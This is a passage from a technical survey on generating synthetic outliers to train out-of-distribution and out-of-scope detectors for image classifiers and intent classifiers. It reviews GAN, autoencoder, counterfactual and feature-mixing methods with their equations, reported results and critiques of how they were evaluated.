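| House numbers | Tiny ImageNet | 49.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 99.9 |
| House numbers | Scenes (LSUN) | 46.3 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 100.0 |

For CIFAR-10, joint training did better than training with real house numbers as outliers on both test sets that can be compared in the table, although the detector still accepted 61% of the scenes. For house numbers, the generated outliers were almost as good as real photographs. Classification accuracy rose from 80.1% to 81.4% on CIFAR-10 and stayed at 93.8% on house numbers.

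The last column adds a penalty for generated images that resemble one another. The pull-away term treats each image as a vector of pixel values and averages the squared cosine of the angle between two images over all pairs in a batch of $M$:

$$\frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i=2}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{i-1}\cos^2\left(G(z_i),\,G(z_j)\right)$$

More varied outliers improved detection in five of the six comparisons, but the CIFAR-10 classifier detected only half as many images of house numbers. Lee and colleagues regard the gains as marginal and leave the term that increases variety optional.

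Lee and colleagues also trained a classifier with images from an ordinary GAN labelled as outliers. This often improved detection, but not always, and the joint method did better in every case. They suggest that imitations of known images can help because an imperfect GAN accidentally produces a few samples at the edge of the data.

These results are probably optimistic, because Lee and colleagues tuned their settings on the test outliers, and Hendrycks and colleagues found little benefit when they ran the same code without that tuning.

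### Outliers that receive confident predictions

Sricharan and Srivastava reverse the generator's aim. Their generator looks for images that are unlike the training data but that the classifier labels with confidence, and the classifier then learns to be unsure about them. In the joint objective, this amounts to having the generator maximise what Lee and colleagues have it minimise:

$$\min_\theta \max_{G,\,D}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{ID}}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(p(G(z))\,\|\,\mathcal{U}\right)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{ID}}\left[\log D(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log\left(1-D(G(z))\right)\right]$$

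The generator and the discriminator are now both trained to make generated images easy to tell from real ones, and the generator competes with the classifier instead. This removes the problem of the shared term, because the generator is trained to produce images on which the classifier is wrongly confident, and the gradient is large on these images. The swapped KL divergence also limits the generator's reward to $\log K$ per image, while $\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{U}\,\|\,p)$ would grow without limit as any class probability approached zero.

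This objective does not keep the generated images near the data, which Sricharan and Srivastava see as an advantage. Lee and colleagues rely on low confidence spreading outwards from the edge of the data. A generator trained to produce images that the classifier labels confidently can find regions where low confidence has not spread, but only if it reaches those regions during training.

Lee and colleagues' method produced what looked like complete characters when the known data were handwritten characters, while the confident-outlier generator produced clear but incomplete ones. Incomplete characters seem safer as outliers, but some could still be valid characters, since an E without its bottom stroke is an F.

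On these characters, the new method performed nearly as well with pictures of clothing as the unknown inputs as a classifier trained on those pictures. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, its AUROC was about 12% higher than that of Lee and colleagues' method, averaged over three datasets of unknown inputs. Sricharan and Srivastava ran both methods themselves, and their short paper presents the results as graphs.

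### How much of the boundary a GAN covers

The evidence that the joint method finds the edge of the data comes from a demonstration with two Gaussian clusters in a plane. An ordinary GAN placed its points inside the clusters, while the generator of Lee and colleagues placed them around the outside. But Vernekar and colleagues found that the classifier had been trained, before the generator, on outliers drawn from a square around the clusters. The classifier therefore already had low confidence outside the clusters, and the generator only had to find those regions. In a real application, nobody has those outliers, and the generator is supposed to supply them.

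Vernekar and colleagues repeated the test without the pre-training, so that the generator and the classifier learned together. After much tuning, the generated points lay close to the clusters, but they covered only part of the boundary and varied little. The result was the same for a three-dimensional dataset made up of two patches on the surface of a sphere.

The balance between the two pulls probably explains this. An ordinary classifier of two clusters is uncertain in the strip between them and confident on the outer side of each. The uncertainty part therefore keeps the generator away from the outer sides, so the classifier receives no outliers there and remains confident. The pre-trained classifier avoids this problem because it is uncertain on every side from the start.

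Vernekar and colleagues infer that coverage must be even worse for images, which have thousands of dimensions. This is plausible, but their only evidence is plots in two and three dimensions. Their objection also casts more doubt on the explanation for the gains than on the measured gains themselves, because outliers that cover only part of the boundary can still improve a detector.

### Boundary samples from an autoencoder

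Later the same year, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation*, replaced the GAN with a conditional variational autoencoder. A variational autoencoder encodes each image as a small cloud of latent points instead of a single point, and a conditional one also receives the class label. Their method relies on the manifold hypothesis, the assumption that real images lie near a surface, called the data manifold, that has far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible pixel values.

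Vernekar and colleagues generate two kinds of outliers. The images of one class are like a patch on a sheet of paper in a room. Outliers of the first kind lie off the sheet, and those of the second kind lie on the sheet but outside the patch.

For an off-manifold outlier, they take a training image $x$ with latent vector $z = h(x)$, where $h$ is the encoder and $g$ the decoder. The columns of the Jacobian

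$$J(x) = \left.\frac{\partial g(z)}{\partial z}\right|_{z=h(x)}$$

show how the decoded image changes as each latent coordinate changes, so they give the directions along the sheet. A random unit vector $v$ perpendicular to all of them points off it, and the outlier is $x + \beta v$, with the step length $\beta$ drawn between 0.1 and 1. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the weight in the joint objective.) MNIST images have 784 pixels and the latent space has 8 dimensions, which leaves 776 perpendicular directions.

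For an on-manifold outlier, they fit a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ to the latent vectors of a class. They then find the ellipsoid

$$(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu) = r^2$$

that encloses 95% of the training data, pick random points on its surface and decode them. The classifier has a reject class, to which both kinds of outlier belong.

Every outlier of the first kind starts from a training image, so these outliers are as varied as the data, and the ellipsoids are built to surround each class. However, some images labelled as outliers may not be outliers. One training image in twenty lies outside its ellipsoid, so a point on the surface may decode to a genuine but unusual digit. The off-manifold changes mostly affect the background, and even the longest step changes a pixel by only about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the digit should remain legible. Even so, classification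 accuracy hardly fell, from 99.0% to 98.9% on MNIST and from 91.9% to 91.2% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

The table shows some of their FPR95 results in percent, with ID as the positive class.

| Known images | Unknown images | No outliers, softmax score | Joint GAN | Autoencoder outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 1.6 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| MNIST | Handwritten letters | 28.0 | 31.0 | 1.6 |
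| MNIST digits 0–4 | MNIST digits 5–9 | 18.2 | 21.9 | 23.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 84.5 | 87.4 | 4.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, classes 0–4 | Fashion-MNIST, classes 5–9 | 73.5 | 55.8 | 19.7 |

In four of these rows, the joint GAN does worse than training without outliers. The autoencoder outliers produce large improvements, except when the unknown inputs are the digits 5–9, which are the nearest outliers to the digits 0–4.

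Vernekar and colleagues take the improvements as evidence of better coverage. But their comparison changes the classifier as well as the outliers, since theirs has a reject class and the joint GAN's has the confidence loss. They also tested only small greyscale images and left CIFAR-10 and ImageNet to future work.

Other researchers have added terms to adversarial training to spread the samples out. *Tail of Distribution GAN (TailGAN)* first trains a GAN that can estimate the density of its own samples. It then trains a second generator with penalties for high density, distance from the data and lack of variety. One penalty compares distances between latent points with distances between the corresponding images, which discourages the generator from mapping different latent points to the same image.

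In *Cascade Watchdog*, Amigo and Bui tie each generated outlier to one MNIST training image and penalise it for lying too near that image or too far from it. They use the outliers to train a binary classifier that checks the images an autoencoder-based detector accepts. Of 653 Fashion-MNIST images that the autoencoder-based detector missed, the binary classifier caught about 40% without rejecting any digits, and 77% when it rejected 3% of the digits.

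### Counterfactual images

Neal, Olson and colleagues (2018), in *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images*, train the generator only to imitate the training images, then search its latent space for outliers. Their task is open-set recognition, which means sorting inputs into the known classes while detecting classes that were absent from training. For example, they treat six CIFAR-10 classes as known and test whether the classifier can detect the other four.

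They train an encoder $E$ and a generator $G$ to reconstruct the known images, with a discriminator to keep the results realistic. An ordinary classifier learns the known classes separately. To make an outlier, they encode a random training image $x$ and follow the gradient for a fixed number of steps to minimise

$$\lVert z - E(x)\rVert^2 + \log\left(1 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k(G(z))}\right),$$

where $z$ is the latent vector and $z_k(G(z))$ is the classifier's logit for class $k$ on the decoded image. The first term keeps the new image close to the original. The second lowers every logit: it is 4.08 for logits of 4, 1 and 0, and 0.02 for −4, −7 and −8, which have the same softmax probabilities. The result is a counterfactual image, an answer to the question of what this picture would look like if it belonged to no known class.

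Neal and colleagues generate 6,400 such images and use them as the reject class of a new classifier. The search resembles attacks that fool classifiers with tiny pixel changes, but the generator produces every candidate, so each should remain a plausible picture. Different starting images produce different outliers, which helps with coverage.

An earlier method, Generative OpenMax, blends the latent vectors of two known images and keeps the results that the classifier labels with low confidence. Neal and colleagues built a version on their own generator and found that it improved AUROC for digits but not for CIFAR-10. This may be because blending two digits can produce an unfamiliar symbol, while blending two animals may not produce anything recognizable.

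Counterfactual images raised AUROC from 88.6% to 91.0% on house numbers and from 97.8% to 98.8% on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, AUROC rose from 67.7% to 69.9%, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points over five random choices of the known classes. Some choices are harder than others for any method, so the improvement could still be consistent across choices, but the averages alone can't show whether it is. On Tiny ImageNet, with 20 known classes, AUROC rose from 57.7% to 58.6%, which is not far above guessing.

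*Counterfactual Zero-Shot and Open-Set Visual Recognition* (2021) objects that there could be infinitely many unseen classes, so nobody can generate counterfactuals for them. It instead generates counterfactuals of the known classes and measures how much a test image differs from them. However, Neal and colleagues need only images just outside the known classes, not pictures of the unseen ones. The objection applies if those images leave much of the space outside the known classes uncovered, and the small gains on photographs suggest they might.

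### The discriminator as detector

The discriminator in a GAN is trained to distinguish known images from generated ones, but it had performed poorly as an outlier detector. Kong and Ramanan (2021), in *OpenGAN*, explain why and propose a remedy. As the generator improves, its images become nearly indistinguishable from known ones, and in the limit the discriminator does no better than chance. A version from partway through training may be useful, but the final one is often a bad choice.

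Kong and Ramanan save the discriminator at many points during training and pick the version that best separates known images from a validation set of real outliers. Generated images can't replace this set, because in Kong and Ramanan's tests a discriminator's accuracy at telling real images from generated ones didn't predict its accuracy at telling known images from real outliers.

The full method can also train on real outliers:

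$$\max_D \min_G\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{ID}}\left[\log D(x)\right] + \lambda_o\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{outliers}}\left[\log(1-D(x))\right] + \lambda_G\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log\left(1-D(G(z))\right)\right]$$

Setting $\lambda_o = 0$ gives an ordinary GAN, called OpenGAN-0. The other important change is that $x$ can be a feature vector from a trained classifier instead of an image. The generator then produces vectors of 512 numbers, which are much easier to imitate than images. The table shows the AUROC of OpenGAN-0 in percent when some classes of a dataset are known and the rest are unknown.

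| Dataset | Softmax score | Counterfactual images | OpenGAN-0, pixels | OpenGAN-0, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.7 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 99.9 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 88.6 | 91.0 | 88.1 | 98.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75.7 | 69.9 | 97.1 | 97.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 57.7 | 58.6 | 79.5 | 90.7 |

These figures may favour OpenGAN, because Kong and Ramanan appear to choose the discriminator and report its score on the same validation images. They also copied the results for counterfactual images from the original paper, where the softmax baseline on CIFAR-10 was 67.7% rather than 75.7%, so counterfactual images only appear to do worse than the baseline on that dataset.

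A second experiment is more convincing because the validation and test outliers can come from different datasets. Tiny ImageNet is the known data, and CIFAR-10, house numbers, MNIST and street scenes each serve in turn as validation and test outliers. Averaged over only the pairs in which the two datasets differ, OpenGAN-0 on features reaches an AUROC of 98.0%, while a binary classifier trained on the real validation outliers, without a GAN, reaches 89.3%. Training OpenGAN on those real outliers as well also gives 98.0%, so here a few real outliers helped in choosing the discriminator but brought no further improvement as training data.

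Real outliers were essential on a harder task, detecting unknown pixels in Cityscapes. This is a collection of street photographs in which every pixel has a class, and the unknown pixels belong to objects such as strollers. Without real outliers, OpenGAN-0 on features scored 70.9%, slightly below the softmax score of 72.1%. With real unknown pixels in training, OpenGAN reached 88.5%, but the binary classifier reached 86.1% without a GAN.

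Most published rankings of these methods come from their inventors. Sricharan and Srivastava, Neal and colleagues, and Kong and Ramanan each rank their own method first, and the joint GAN does much worse when others run it than in the original paper. OpenGAN on features has the highest scores, but it is the only one of these detectors that depends on real outliers to choose which version of the network to keep. The latest of these comparisons dates from 2021, so none of them compares GAN outliers with newer detectors.

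## Generating unknown intents in a latent space

The joint GAN method corrects its generator by passing gradients back through each generated image. This works because a slight change in a pixel's brightness slightly changes the classifier's uncertainty. Sentences are made of discrete words, which can't be adjusted by such small amounts. Methods that generate unknown intents therefore operate mostly on vectors in a latent space, and some never produce a sentence.

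### Why a sampled word blocks the gradient

A decoder writes a request one word at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary and draws a word according to those probabilities. Suppose that after "turn on the" it gives 0.6 to "Bluetooth", 0.3 to "flashlight" and 0.1 to "radio", and draws "Bluetooth". If the latent vector moves a little, the probabilities may become 0.61, 0.29 and 0.10, but the same random draw still gives "Bluetooth".

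Write $\tilde z$ for the latent vector, $\tilde x$ for the decoded sentence and $H$ for the entropy of the classifier's prediction. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial \tilde z} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial \tilde x}\,\frac{\partial \tilde x}{\partial \tilde z},$$

and the last factor is zero almost everywhere, because the words stay the same. At the few points where a word switches, the derivative doesn't exist. The classifier may be far too confident about the sentence, but the generator gets no information about which way to move the vector.

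### A GAN that imitates sentence vectors

The simplest way around the problem is to generate a vector instead of a sentence. In *Out-of-domain Detection based on Generative Adversarial Network*, Ryu, Koo and colleagues (2018) represent each request as a vector of 300 numbers and train a GAN to imitate these vectors. The discriminator then serves as the detector, rejecting any request that it scores as probably generated. The vectors come from a network trained to name the domain of a request, such as alarms or trains. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2018) trained this network in *Neural sentence embedding using only in-domain sentences for out-of-domain sentence detection*.

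An unmodified GAN did badly because its generator produced nearly identical vectors. Ryu and colleagues removed the generator's bias terms, the constants that each layer adds whatever its input, and this alone cut the error rate from 15.9% to 9.2%. They also added a feature-matching loss,

$$\left\lVert \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{ID}}\left[f(x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[f(G(z))\right]\right\rVert^2,$$

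where $f$ is a hidden layer of the discriminator. It rewards the generator for matching the average features of real requests, not just for getting single vectors past the discriminator.

The dataset had 6,268 Korean sentences, including 706 about hotels, messages and small talk, which the system did not support. The test set combined these 706 with a fifth of the supported sentences. Detectors were compared by equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of unknown sentences wrongly accepted equals the share of known sentences wrongly rejected. The full GAN reached 8.96%, compared with 9.24% for an autoencoder that rejects sentences it reconstructs badly. Ryu and colleagues report the difference as statistically significant, but it amounts to about two of the 706 unknown sentences.

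The discriminator's average scores are more informative than the error rates. It gave an average of 98.7% to the requests it was trained on and 0.2% to generated vectors. If the generator had imitated the data well, both averages would be near 50%. The discriminator was presumably still useful because the generator imitated the data poorly, since Kong and Ramanan found that good imitation ruins a discriminator as a detector.

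Zheng and colleagues later tested the same design on OSQ, their name for the out-of-scope dataset of Larson and colleagues. It reached an AUROC of 52.2%, barely better than guessing, and they conclude that generating continuous features did not help. But their version also identified the right intent for only 70.4% of known requests, compared with 92.6% for an ordinary classifier. With accuracy that low, the network had probably not trained properly, so the result is weak evidence against the approach in general.

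### From a latent code to a sentence and back

Ryu and colleagues thought a GAN that produced actual sentences could do better. Zheng and colleagues built such a system, POG (pseudo OOD sample generation), which combines an autoencoder, a GAN and an extra intent classifier.

The autoencoder turns a request $x$ into a latent code and learns to recover the request from a noisy copy of it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{ID},\;\epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)}\left[-\log P\left(x \mid \mathrm{Enc}(x)+\epsilon\right)\right]$$

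Without the noise, a generated code that fell slightly off the real ones could decode to nonsense.

The GAN imitates the codes. It is a Wasserstein GAN, whose discriminator $D$ outputs an unrestricted score instead of a probability, and the losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_D = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\left[D(G(\epsilon))\right] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{ID}}\left[D(\mathrm{Enc}(x))\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\hat z}\left[\left(\lVert\nabla D(\hat z)\rVert - 1\right)^2\right], \qquad \mathcal{L}_G = -\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\left[D(G(\epsilon))\right].$$

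The last term of $\mathcal{L}_D$ keeps the slope of $D$ close to one at points $\hat z$ between real and generated codes. With this limit on the slope, the gap between the average scores approximates the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is the average distance the generated codes would have to move to match the real ones. If all real codes were at 0 on a line and all generated codes at 5, the distance would be 5, and moving the generated codes to 4.9 would reduce it to 4.9. The generator therefore gets a usable gradient even when the discriminator separates the two sets perfectly.

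If the generator matched the known requests completely, its codes would decode to ordinary supported requests. The auxiliary intent classifier prevents this. It learns to predict the intent of reconstructed known requests, and the generator is then also trained to raise the entropy of the classifier's predictions on generated requests. The GAN therefore pulls the generator towards the known requests, while the classifier pushes it away from any one intent, as in the joint method for images.

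Unlike in the joint method, the auxiliary classifier never trains on the outliers. Once the generator is trained, Zheng and colleagues generate as many requests as there are known ones. They then train a separate intent classifier, using cross-entropy on the known requests and the entropy regularisation described earlier, with a weight of 1, on the generated ones. This classifier has the same structure as the auxiliary one, so it would probably be unsure about many of the generated requests even without training on them, which limits how much they can improve it.

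POG's decoder is also limited to the words in the known training requests, so it can't produce "Bluetooth" unless one of those requests mentions it. It can only combine those words in new ways, as in "Please obtain French", one of its published outputs.

### Soft tokens

The auxiliary classifier reads decoded sentences, so the discreteness problem returns. A text classifier represents each word by a vector, its embedding. Zheng and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the classifier in POG the average of all embeddings, weighted by the decoder's probabilities, instead of the embedding of a single chosen word. This average is called a soft token.

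Take embeddings of two numbers, with (2, 1) for "Bluetooth", (0, 3) for "flashlight" and (4, 1) for "radio". The soft token for probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 is

$$0.6\,(2,1) + 0.3\,(0,3) + 0.1\,(4,1) = (1.6,\ 1.6).$$

When the probabilities shift to 0.61, 0.29 and 0.10, it becomes (1.62, 1.58). The classifier's input has moved slightly in a definite direction, so the gradient can pass from the classifier through the decoder to the generator.

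Real requests contain whole words, not blends that are 60% "Bluetooth". Zheng and colleagues therefore divide the decoder's logits by a temperature that falls from 1 towards 0 during training. At a temperature of 0.5, the three probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At 0.1, "Bluetooth" has 99.9%, so the soft token is almost the embedding of one real word. But at very low temperatures the soft token barely changes when the logits change slightly, and the original problem returns. Lowering the temperature gradually lets the generator learn most of what it needs before that happens.

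The alternative is the policy gradient, a technique from reinforcement learning that does sample real words. Applied to the entropy, it rests on the identity

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\left[H(\tilde x)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\left[H(\tilde x)\,\nabla\log P(\tilde x\mid \tilde z)\right],$$

where the gradient is taken with respect to the generator's weights and the classifier is fixed. The right-hand side differentiates the probability of a sentence instead of the sentence itself, and probabilities are smooth. In effect, sentences with high entropy become more likely. But the training program has to estimate the expectation from a handful of sampled sentences, so the estimate is noisy. Zheng and colleagues use the policy gradient in the version of POG that leaves out soft tokens.

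### Results on three kinds of unknown request

Zheng and colleagues tested POG on OSQ and on Chinese requests to Bixby, Samsung's voice assistant. The Bixby data have 1,310 intents in 67 domains, and 310 randomly chosen intents served as unknown. The classifier was trained to predict the domain, not the intent. An unknown request about alarms may therefore have a valid domain label, and it is unclear why the classifier should give it low confidence. A third test set contains 1,200 chitchat and nonsense utterances from Bixby's logs. All figures are AUROC in percent, averaged over ten runs.

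| Method | OSQ | Bixby, unknown intents | Bixby, chitchat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score, no outliers | 92.86 | 72.66 | 88.41 |
| ODIN, no outliers | 95.14 | 72.90 | 90.25 |
| Known requests with words replaced at random, as outliers | 94.01 | 73.24 | 96.28 |
| POG | 95.41 | 73.83 | 98.53 |
| POG without noise in the autoencoder | 94.03 | 71.01 | 94.26 |
| POG without soft tokens | 93.85 | 72.09 | 94.08 |
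| POG with unlabelled requests | 95.83 | 75.86 | 98.60 |

POG does better than every other method in the table on all three sets, but its margin varies with the method and the test set. On OSQ it is 2.6 points ahead of the softmax score but only 0.3 ahead of ODIN, which needs neither outliers nor a generator. On the Bixby intents, the hardest test and the one closest to the Bluetooth example, it gains 1.2 points over the softmax score. The large gain is on chitchat, which is easy to recognise as out-of-distribution.

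Even on chitchat, crude outliers bring much of the benefit. Replacing about half the words of known requests at random takes a few lines of code and raises the AUROC by 7.9 points. POG adds another 2.3. Its advantage is clearer on FPR95, which measures error at a single threshold. POG's error is 7.7%, compared with 19.2% for random replacement and 52.3% without outliers, though Zheng and colleagues don't state clearly which class is positive in this metric. Accuracy on known requests rises slightly, from 92.6% to 93.3% on OSQ and from 91.2% to 91.4% on the Bixby data.

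Ablations, tests that leave out one component, show that POG depends on both the noise and the soft tokens. If either is removed, POG performs about as well as random replacement on OSQ and worse on the other two datasets. On the Bixby intents, both reduced versions fall below the softmax score, so the outliers they generated made detection worse there.

In the last row, the autoencoder and the discriminator also train on unlabelled requests that mix known and unknown intents. The latent space can then represent phrases that occur in no supported request, and the auxiliary classifier steers the generator towards them. For OSQ, the mixture contained 10,000 known requests and only 250 unknown ones, and the gain was 0.4 points. For Bixby, it contained 20,000 requests from user logs, and the gain was 2.0 points on the unknown intents. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the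 small share of unknown requests in the OSQ mixture. Using the same unlabelled requests directly as outliers did not work. This variant has an unfair advantage over the other methods in the table because it trains on examples of what users ask for beyond the supported intents. A company with a deployed assistant can realistically get such examples from its logs, but a product that hasn't launched yet has no logs.

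### A failed replication

Zheng and colleagues also report an area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) of 98.94% for POG on OSQ, compared with an AUROC of 95.41%. The AUPR means little until we know which class is positive. Precision is the share of inputs assigned to the positive class that belong to it, so a detector that guesses at random has a precision equal to that class's share of the test set. OSQ has 4,500 known and 1,000 unknown test requests, so chance is 82% if the known requests are the positive class and 18% if the unknown ones are.

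Zheng and colleagues say that OOD inputs are the positive class. But in their results, the nearly random GAN detector, with an AUROC of 52.2%, has an AUPR of 82.8%, which is the chance level when in-distribution inputs are the positive class.

Known requests must have been the positive class, because the reported AUPR of 98.94% would otherwise be impossible. An AUROC of 95.41% means that 4.59% of the pairs of known and unknown requests are in the wrong order. If unknown requests are positive, the AUPR is highest when 46 of them rank below every known request and the other 954 rank above them all. That gives an AUPR of about 96%. If known requests are positive, the highest possible AUPR is about 99%, which is enough to allow the reported figure.

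This is an inference from the printed numbers. The choice of positive class seems to change even within the Bixby results of Zheng and colleagues, where two detectors with AUROCs of 72.7% and 71.7% have AUPRs of 86.4% and 46.0%. It is more sensible to ignore the AUPRs and compare AUROCs, which don't depend on that choice.

### Mixing the features of known intents

A much simpler method needs neither a decoder nor a GAN. Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training*, encode requests with BERT, a pretrained language model that turns each one into a vector of 768 numbers. They take the vectors $h_\alpha$ and $h_\beta$ of two requests with different intents and form the outlier

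$$h^{\text{oos}} = \theta\,h_\beta + (1-\theta)\,h_\alpha, \qquad \theta\sim U(0,1).$$

This is a convex combination, a point on the straight line between the two vectors. Suppose "turn on the flashlight" has the vector $h_\beta = (4, 1)$ and "wake me at six" has $h_\alpha = (0, 3)$. With $\theta = 0.25$ the outlier is

$$0.25\,(4,1) + 0.75\,(0,3) = (1,\ 2.5).$$

The outlier goes into a reject class, and the classifier trains on all $K+1$ classes with an ordinary cross-entropy loss. It rejects a request when the reject class has the highest probability, so no threshold is needed.

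The discreteness of text is not an obstacle here, because each outlier is a smooth function of two vectors and is never turned into a sentence. BERT is trained along with the classifier, so it can move the known intents into tight clusters and leave the space between them for the outliers. In plots of the trained vectors by Zhan and colleagues, the intents are more compact than after ordinary training.

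The formula can produce outliers that are very close to real requests. With $\theta = 0.95$, the outlier in the example is (3.8, 1.1), which is almost the flashlight request but still goes into the reject class. One draw in ten from $U(0,1)$ is below 0.05 or above 0.95. Zhan and colleagues regard these outliers as the most valuable because they force the classifier to draw a close boundary. But they can equally contaminate the reject class with examples of known intents, and so can a point halfway between two intents that lies inside a third.

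Mixing also produces only vectors that lie between the known intents. To represent requests unrelated to any of them, Zhan and colleagues add sentences from public datasets of business reviews, film reviews and questions about encyclopedia articles. Each training batch has roughly one of these sentences and four mixed vectors for every known request.

They tested the method on the OSQ dataset, which is also called CLINC150. They kept a quarter, a half or three quarters of the 150 intents as known and moved the rest into the unknown class, together with the 1,200 out-of-scope requests. The table shows accuracy over all classes and the F1 score for the unknown class, both as percentages. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where recall is the share of unknown requests that the classifier rejects.

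| Outliers in training | Accuracy, 25% of intents known | F1 unknown, 25% known | Accuracy, 75% known | F1 unknown, 75% known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | – | 57.4 | – |
| Public sentences only | 37.6 | 36.9 | 69.6 | 48.3 |
| Mixed vectors only | 82.0 | 87.8 | 84.2 | 80.4 |
| Both | 88.4 | 92.4 | 88.1 | 86.3 |

Mixed vectors account for most of the improvement, and adding the public sentences helps further. This is consistent with their positions in the latent space, since mixed vectors lie between the known intents and the public sentences mostly lie elsewhere. The choice of public sentences hardly mattered, as replacing the half million sentences with customer questions to a bank or programming questions changed the accuracy by less than one point.

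The figures with 25% of intents known are less impressive than they look. About 80% of the test requests in that setting are unknown, so a system that rejected everything would have an accuracy of about 80% and an F1 score of 89% on the unknown class. The strongest rival's accuracy was lower, at 76.5%. The comparison is more meaningful with 75% of intents known, where rejecting everything would give an accuracy of only 41%. The method's accuracy there is 88.1%, 1.8 points above the best rival's, and its F1 score on unknown requests is 3.2 points higher. On another dataset, with 77 banking intents and again three quarters of them known, its F1 score on unknown requests was 60.7%. Like the Bixby intents, these are close to one another, and the detector again makes many errors.

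Adding more mixed vectors can reduce accuracy. In a test on the banking data with 100 known requests per batch, accuracy was stable over a wide range of outlier numbers but dropped sharply at 5,000 per batch. Zhan and colleagues suspect that some blends fall inside known intents. Imbalance is at least as likely an explanation, because with fifty outliers to every known request, the classifier can lower its loss by rejecting almost everything. *A Deep Generative Distance-Based Classifier for Out-of-Domain Detection with Mahalanobis Space* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar effect with real, labelled unknown requests, which can't be accidental blends. Doubling the number of these requests in training from 2,000 to 4,000 raised the F1 score on unknown intents from 67.7% to 77.7% but lowered it on known intents from 64.6% to 44.9%.

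*Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* (2024) keeps the formula and draws $\theta$ from a specified range so that each round of training includes hard, medium and easy outliers. It also adds sentences from public datasets. The stated aim of the range is variety, but narrowing it would also exclude blends that nearly coincide with a known request.

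### When each intent has only a few examples

Contamination gets worse when there is little data. With only five examples of an intent, most of its region contains no training vectors. If a synthetic outlier is made by blending one of those examples with another intent, and the blend stays close to the example, it falls inside this region, and the classifier learns to reject inputs that belong to the intent.

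In *A Closer Look at Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Intent Detection*, Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2022) tested their earlier method on CLINC150 with a quarter of the intents known and five examples of each. Its F1 score was 92.2% on unknown requests but 47.6% on known ones, so an assistant using it would reject many of the requests it was built to handle.

They address this by generating more known data before mixing. They train a denoising autoencoder on the BERT vectors. It randomly sets 30% of the numbers in a vector to zero and learns to restore them. Each pass through the autoencoder produces a slightly different vector, which keeps the original's label. They generate fifteen such vectors for every real example, which fills in the region around each intent, and then mix vectors from the enlarged set.

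The table gives F1 scores in percent, averaged over all classes including the unknown one, with five examples per intent. SEG is an older detector trained without outliers. It models each intent as a Gaussian cluster and rejects requests that fall in sparse regions.

| Method | 25% of intents known | 50% known | 75% known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing | 48.8 | 50.6 | 54.3 |
| Mixing, with generated known vectors | 62.2 | 64.8 | 68.3 |
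| SEG | 36.1 | 51.9 | 62.6 |
| SEG, with generated known vectors | 64.3 | 72.1 | 70.7 |

Zhan and colleagues present the last row as evidence that their generated vectors also help other detectors. But that row has the best result in every column, so in this test the improvement came from the additional known data, and a detector without outliers made better use of it. With so few examples, a developer should probably work on representing the known intents before generating unknown ones.

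Xu and colleagues also do without outliers. They compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each known intent and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ shared by all intents, and score a request with features $f(x)$ by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest mean:

$$\mathrm{Score}(x) = \max_c\; -\left(f(x)-\mu_c\right)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\left(f(x)-\mu_c\right)$$

The matrix rescales the distance so that deviations count less in directions where requests with the same intent vary a lot. On CLINC150, the F1 score for unknown intents was 91.4% when a quarter of the intents were known. It dropped to 65.1% when three quarters were known, while mixing reached 86.3% in that setting.

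Most of the 21-point gap between mixing and the Mahalanobis distance could come from the encoder or from differences in the test sets, rather than from the outliers. Xu and colleagues used a smaller recurrent network instead of BERT. Both papers also tested the same third detector, which trains on no outliers, and with three quarters of the intents known it scored 62.8% with the recurrent network and 80.4% with BERT.

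## Generating unknown intents directly as text

A generator that writes its outliers as sentences needs no latent space, and a person can read every sample. However, no gradient passes back through the sampling of a word, an obstacle that Zheng and colleagues avoided in POG by using soft tokens.

### Rewarding a generator word by word

*OodGAN* (Marek, Auvray and colleagues, 2021) builds on SeqGAN, a GAN for text that treats writing as a series of decisions. The generator is a small recurrent network that writes one word at a time. Two other networks then score the finished sentence. The discriminator's score is the probability it assigns to the sentence being a real request, and an intent classifier's score is the entropy of its prediction, as in POG.

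Both scores serve as rewards, and the generator learns by policy gradient, the technique that Zheng and colleagues used when they left out soft tokens. It makes well-rewarded choices of words more likely:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} Q(y_t)\,\nabla\log G(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\right]$$

Here $G$ is the generator's probability for the word $y_t$, and $Q(y_t)$ is the expected reward after choosing it. Only complete sentences receive a reward, so the program finishes each partial sentence several times at random and averages the rewards. If three ways of continuing "turn on the Bluetooth" receive 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6, the estimate of $Q$ for "Bluetooth" is 0.6.

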